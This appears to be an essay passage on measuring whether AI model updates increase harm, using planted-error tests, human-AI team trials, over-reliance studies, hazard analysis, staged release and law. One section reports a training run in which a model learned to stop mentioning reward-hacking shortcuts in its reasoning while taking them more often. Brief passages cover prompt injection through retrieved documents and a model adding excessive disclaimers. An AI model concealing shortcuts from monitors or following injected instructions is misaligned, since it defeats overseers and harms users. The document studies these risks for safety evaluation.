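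Planting 200 errors per version leaves a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the factor by which the uncaught share changed is about 1.5 to 4.0, so total harm could have fallen by 7% or risen by 140%. Uncertainty in the error rates widens that range. If the rates come from a test of 5,000 tasks, on which the old version made 100 harmful errors and the new one 50, the range is from a 17% fall to a 170% rise. If each reviewer sees 20 of the planted errors, even modest differences in skill between reviewers could make 200 errors only about as informative as 100 independent ones.

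So the update probably raises harm, but the insurer can't be sure. The insurer would release it if it blocks only updates proven harmful, but not if it requires evidence of safety. The Swedish screening trial, MASAI, settled this choice in advance by setting 20% as the largest acceptable increase in interval cancers. The insurer's result is far from meeting such a standard.

The planted errors must also resemble real ones. A better model's remaining errors may be subtler, so researchers should plant mistakes that each version has made on tasks with known answers. Cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, which lower the compatibility score, are a good source because users have had no reason to check there.

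The frequency of planted errors also matters, because people find rare targets harder to spot. A session packed with errors will make reviewers look more careful than they are. At a realistic rate of 1 in 100, planting 200 errors requires 20,000 pieces of work, and somebody has to remove every planted error that reviewers miss before it does damage.

### Trials of people with the model

Evaluators can plant errors in the model's output to measure how often people catch them. A trial in which people do a whole job with the model also shows the mistakes they make by rejecting good advice, how long they take and how much work they leave undone.

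*AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT helps researchers check published social science. The study randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as much as they liked, and some had to let ChatGPT do the work with minimal guidance. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a study's results from the original data and code, look for coding errors and propose further checks. According to the accepted manuscript, each event included studies with errors that the organisers had already found but not made public. These are close to ideal planted errors because real researchers made them.

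An earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), gives the detailed results. A major error is one that could affect the study's conclusions.

| | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.36 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.42 | 0.94 | 0.51 |

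The teams with AI assistance found fewer than half as many major errors as the teams without it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). They also found fewer minor errors, but that difference was smaller and could be due to chance. The first row alone would suggest that AI assistance was harmless.

The reason is less certain. Among the assisted teams, those that sent ChatGPT fewer prompts found more errors. This is consistent with over-reliance, but struggling teams may have asked for more help. The gap in major errors appeared only among teams using the statistical program Stata, not among those using R. Nobody predicted this difference, so it may be due to chance, though it could also help explain the gap.

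The trial compared AI with no AI, so it doesn't show what happens when a model improves. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and today's models would probably do far better, especially in the AI-led teams. A developer could test the effect of an improvement by giving one group of teams the old version and another group the new one, and describing both versions the same way. This would avoid the flaw Collins found in the recruiting experiment.

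In trials, people also need to work with the AI the way they will once it is deployed, because a good result under one arrangement doesn't carry over to a hospital that uses another. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 health care studies, which found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. It also describes a randomised trial of a more successful arrangement, in which people working with an AI screened cancer patients for research studies as accurately as people reading the charts by hand, and much faster.

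### Tests for over-reliance

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual definition of over-reliance as a behavior, in which people accept a wrong output or delegate a task they shouldn't. Asking people in a survey how much they trust a model therefore doesn't measure over-reliance, because someone may distrust a model and still copy its answers to save time.

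In the most informative tests, people give their own answer, see the AI's answer and can then change their minds. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compiled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, including diagnoses by dermatologists and judgements of news headlines. When the AI disagreed with people, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. On average, then, ignoring good advice hurt these people's decisions more than following bad advice did.

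Recording people's first answers greatly changes how much reliance a test measures. The AI was wrong in 23% of cases. In about 10% of all cases the person had already made the same mistake, and in the other 13% the person had disagreed but switched to the AI's answer a fifth of the time. People therefore ended up with the wrong answer the AI gave in about 55% of the cases where it erred, but its advice was responsible for only about 11 of those 55 percentage points. If a test recorded only final answers, the whole 55% would look like over-reliance. The 61% reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* may overstate reliance for the same reason.

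But the 55% also matters for the release test, because an error that a person would have made anyway still gets through and does the same damage. One figure measures how many of the AI's errors reach the world, and the other measures how many of those the AI caused.

Asking people for their own answer first makes them think about the case before they see the advice. Most chatbot users don't do that, so the test may understate their over-reliance. These tests also work much better for diagnosing moles than for advice about a marriage. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a chatbot's answer may be partly right, or may concern a matter, such as a relationship, that has no agreed right answer.

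Reliance also changes over time. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term *calibration debt* for a growing gap between how much people rely on a model and how much its reliability justifies. Satisfactory results widen the gap day by day, while severe failures may be too rare to close it. A single test in the week after release would miss this growth, so an employer should repeat the test every few months.

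### Scores weighted by harm

Berger and colleagues propose a method that makes the system depend less on how people respond to the AI's advice. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides. This was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. But between 22% and 49% of cases needed the second person.

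But the new arrangement was more accurate than advice only when the AI was right, by 10.4 points. When the AI was wrong, the new arrangement was 11.9 points less accurate, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses. The new arrangement would still do more harm than advice if mistakes were more than about three times as harmful in the cases the AI gets wrong as in the cases it gets right.

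A harm-weighted score makes this kind of reversal visible. The developer gives each error a weight that reflects the damage it would do, then adds up the weights instead of counting errors. Suppose an old version makes 20 errors with a weight of 1 each, while a new one makes nine such errors and one with a weight of 50. The new version makes half as many errors, but the weighted total rises from 20 to 59.

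An evaluation can count some failures as worse than others. AA-Omniscience does this in a simple way by penalizing wrong answers. OpenAI does it in a more elaborate way by grading unsafe answers about biology according to the damage they could do.

People disagree about the weights in such scores, and a single rare error can decide the result. In the example, one error accounts for 39 points of difference, and it might not recur if the developer ran the test again. Disagreement about weights is easier to handle, because the developer can report the weight at which the verdict changes, such as the factor of three above, and readers can judge whether the real harm is greater or smaller than that.

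### Hazard analysis of the whole system

Every method so far requires somebody to know which errors to look for. Hazard analysis is a way of finding out. One of the best-known methods is *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which grew out of the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Kasneci and Kasneci summarise the view behind it: accidents emerge from interactions between technology, people and organisations, and not just from one part breaking. An STPA has four steps:

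1. List the losses to prevent, such as a death, and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and what information each controller gets back.
3. For each action a controller can take, ask when it would be dangerous to take it, to omit it, to take it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Work out how each dangerous case could arise, including through a controller's mistaken belief about what is going on.

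The Uber crash shows how this works. The driving software and the operator both controlled the brakes, and managers controlled the operator's job. In step 3, a team would ask when it is dangerous for the software to brake late, and one answer is whenever the operator isn't watching. In step 4, the team would ask how the operator would know that the software was holding back from braking. There was no alert. The team would also ask how managers would know that operators had stopped watching. Supervisors rarely looked at the video. Both gaps existed before the crash, and neither required anything to malfunction. This analysis benefits from hindsight, and a team working in 2017 might have listed these gaps among hundreds of others.

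*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to frontier AI, starting from a published sketch of how a company might argue that its safeguards would contain an AI agent even if the agent tried to cause harm. Mylius concluded that STPA can identify causes of failure that a less structured analysis may miss. The analysis was done on paper and doesn't show that companies using STPA have fewer accidents.

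Hazard analysis is especially useful when an improvement creates a new way for harm to occur. Kasneci and Kasneci give the example of letting a model look up documents before it answers. This can make answers more accurate, but a document may contain hidden instructions that the model then follows, an attack called *prompt injection*. An accuracy test on trustworthy documents would detect only the benefit. In an STPA, analysts would include the documents in the diagram and consider what happens if an attacker writes one.

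A developer can use STPA to choose which errors to plant, but not to judge whether a new danger outweighs an old one, because the method produces no probabilities.

### Staged release and monitoring

In a staged release, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users and compares its incidents per use with the old version's. Dividing by use is essential because if incidents double while use triples, each use has become safer, although total harm has risen.

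The rarer a harm is, the more uses a developer needs to detect an increase in it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 incidents per 100,000 uses, a developer needs about 2.4 million uses of each version. A chatbot with 500 million weekly users reaches that in a few hours, but a hospital that reads 50,000 scans a year would need about 48 years for each version. If the harm occurs once in 100 million uses, detecting a doubling would take about 2.4 billion uses of each version.

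These calculations assume that somebody notices every incident, but an incident log can improve simply because people have stopped looking.

One way to estimate how many errors remain in finished work is to have two experts independently check a random sample of it. If one finds 60 errors, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists, then the second expert has found half of the errors the first one found. Assuming the second expert also found half of all the errors, the sample contains about 100 (60 × 50 / 30). The experts found 80 between them, so both missed about 20. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate is too low if both experts overlook the same kind of error, which is likely if they use the same AI to help them.

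Another remedy is to wait for the outcome, as the MASAI researchers did by counting interval cancers, but bad advice about a relationship leaves no similar record to count.

Public incident databases are less informative. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, and counted a report as a case of over-reliance only if all three agreed. The number of such reports grew as AI spread, and their share of all incidents remained substantial. Without knowing how much people used AI each year, we can't tell whether the average use became more or less dangerous.

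Monitoring should also follow whole conversations or jobs. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that a request may look harmless at every step and still lead to a dangerous outcome, and that false information in a model's memory can affect its behaviour weeks later.

### When developers train on a safety measure

A safety measure can stop working if developers train the model to do well on it. Developers often read a model's written reasoning for signs of *reward hacking*, which means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly. If they penalise the model for writing about shortcuts, it may learn to stop mentioning them but keep taking them.

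*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which this happened. A penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures are from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

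If those signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the figures work out as follows.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Shortcuts had become more common, and those that no one could have caught by reading the reasoning had roughly quadrupled. Someone who counted words would instead have reported a 61% fall.

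In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. The run was small and not part of any model Google released, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But the same mechanism made Mythos Preview add excessive disclaimers when a reward for honesty encouraged them.

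Developers can keep a safety measure reliable by leaving it out of training as far as possible. It still becomes somewhat less reliable when they try many versions of a model and release the one with the best score. The best score may come from a safer version or from one whose faults the test happens to miss, and the latter becomes more likely as developers try more versions. It therefore makes sense to reserve at least one test for the final decision, and to replace that test after a failure instead of adjusting the model until it passes.

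The same applies to people. Reviewers who get a bonus for catching planted errors have a reason to learn what planted errors look like.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating the catch rate. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems, such as software for selecting job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

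The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Act doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer must catch, so a company could appoint a trained person with a stop button, document the arrangement and never find out whether that person notices errors. Kasneci and Kasneci warn of such "fictional human oversight", in which reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to disagree. Regulators could ask for the results of a planted-error test, which would be better evidence of effective oversight than a description of the reviewer's duties.

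American state laws deal with incidents after they happen. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours from 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's definition of such an incident focuses on extreme events, such as a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone. It wouldn't cover cancers that radiologists miss because an AI missed them, however many there were. The reports will also be of limited use for comparing versions of a model unless developers also report how much people used each one.

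### Objections

A developer can't foresee every use of its system. OpenAI doesn't know who will ask ChatGPT about a drug dose or what they will do with the answer, and it learns the number of uses only after release. But a developer can use the test to work out in advance how much use can grow before total harm rises. If an update halves the error rate but raises the share of errors that go uncaught by a quarter, harm per use falls by 37.5%, so total harm rises only if use grows by more than 60%. The developer can release the update and repeat the test when growth approaches 60%. Customers can also do some of the testing. A hospital knows its own radiologists and caseload, so it can plant errors that no developer would think of.

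Nobody can test unforeseen uses, and a product as general as a chatbot has many of them. For these uses, limiting what the model can do without approval helps more than a better estimate of the risk.

Published trials lag behind companies that release a model every few months, but most of the delay comes from analysis and publication. Brodeur and colleagues held their last event in November 2024 and published in June 2026, long after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default. The synthesis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues covers only studies published up to June 2023. Yet each of Brodeur's events took one day, and all the participants together worked for at most about 2,000 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost $200,000, a small sum for a leading developer. The organisers could also reuse the materials, as long as the errors stayed secret.

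Developers can save time by using V(x) to forecast how accurate people will be with a new model, as Agarwal and colleagues did, and then running a small trial to check whether the forecast was roughly right. A quick trial can't detect a loss of skill over several years, so a company that tests only before release will miss it.

Rare harms are harder to measure. If a developer observes a million uses without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as 3 per million (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). That rate is far too high for a disaster that would kill thousands of people, and running the system longer to collect more data risks causing one. Developers can instead count near misses, such as blocked attempts to get around a restriction, which are more common. This works only if near misses and disasters have similar causes. Otherwise, the remaining option is to limit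 the severity of the harm, which doesn't require knowing how likely it is. For example, developers can deny an agent the permissions it would need to do great damage, or cut off a model's internet access during a security test.

Holding back a better model can also lead to deaths or financial losses. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* argues that an imperfect AI is most useful when people perform worst. Its example is a tired researcher on a night shift who spots only half of all hazards. If an AI spotted 70% and its misses were independent of the researcher's, together they would miss 15%. If their misses were moderately correlated (0.3), they would miss about 22%, still less than half of what the researcher misses alone.

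The paper also cites research in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. At a hospital that makes 1,000 diagnoses a month, each month without such a tool would mean 100 more errors. But suppose the tool might instead raise this hospital's error rate to 27%, and that nobody would notice for a year. That would mean 600 extra errors. Delaying deployment for a one-month trial that reliably distinguished the two cases would then be worthwhile only if the chance of the bad case were above one in seven.

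Many improvements to AI models are probably less risky than that, and a developer who delayed every update for a full trial would do more harm than good. It makes sense to reserve full trials for updates that could set off one of the four routes: a large gain in apparent reliability, new permissions, a sharp rise in use, or errors in unfamiliar places. The hospital could also give the tool to half its wards, chosen at random, while it waits. This would halve the harm from the delay and show how its own doctors use the tool with real patients.
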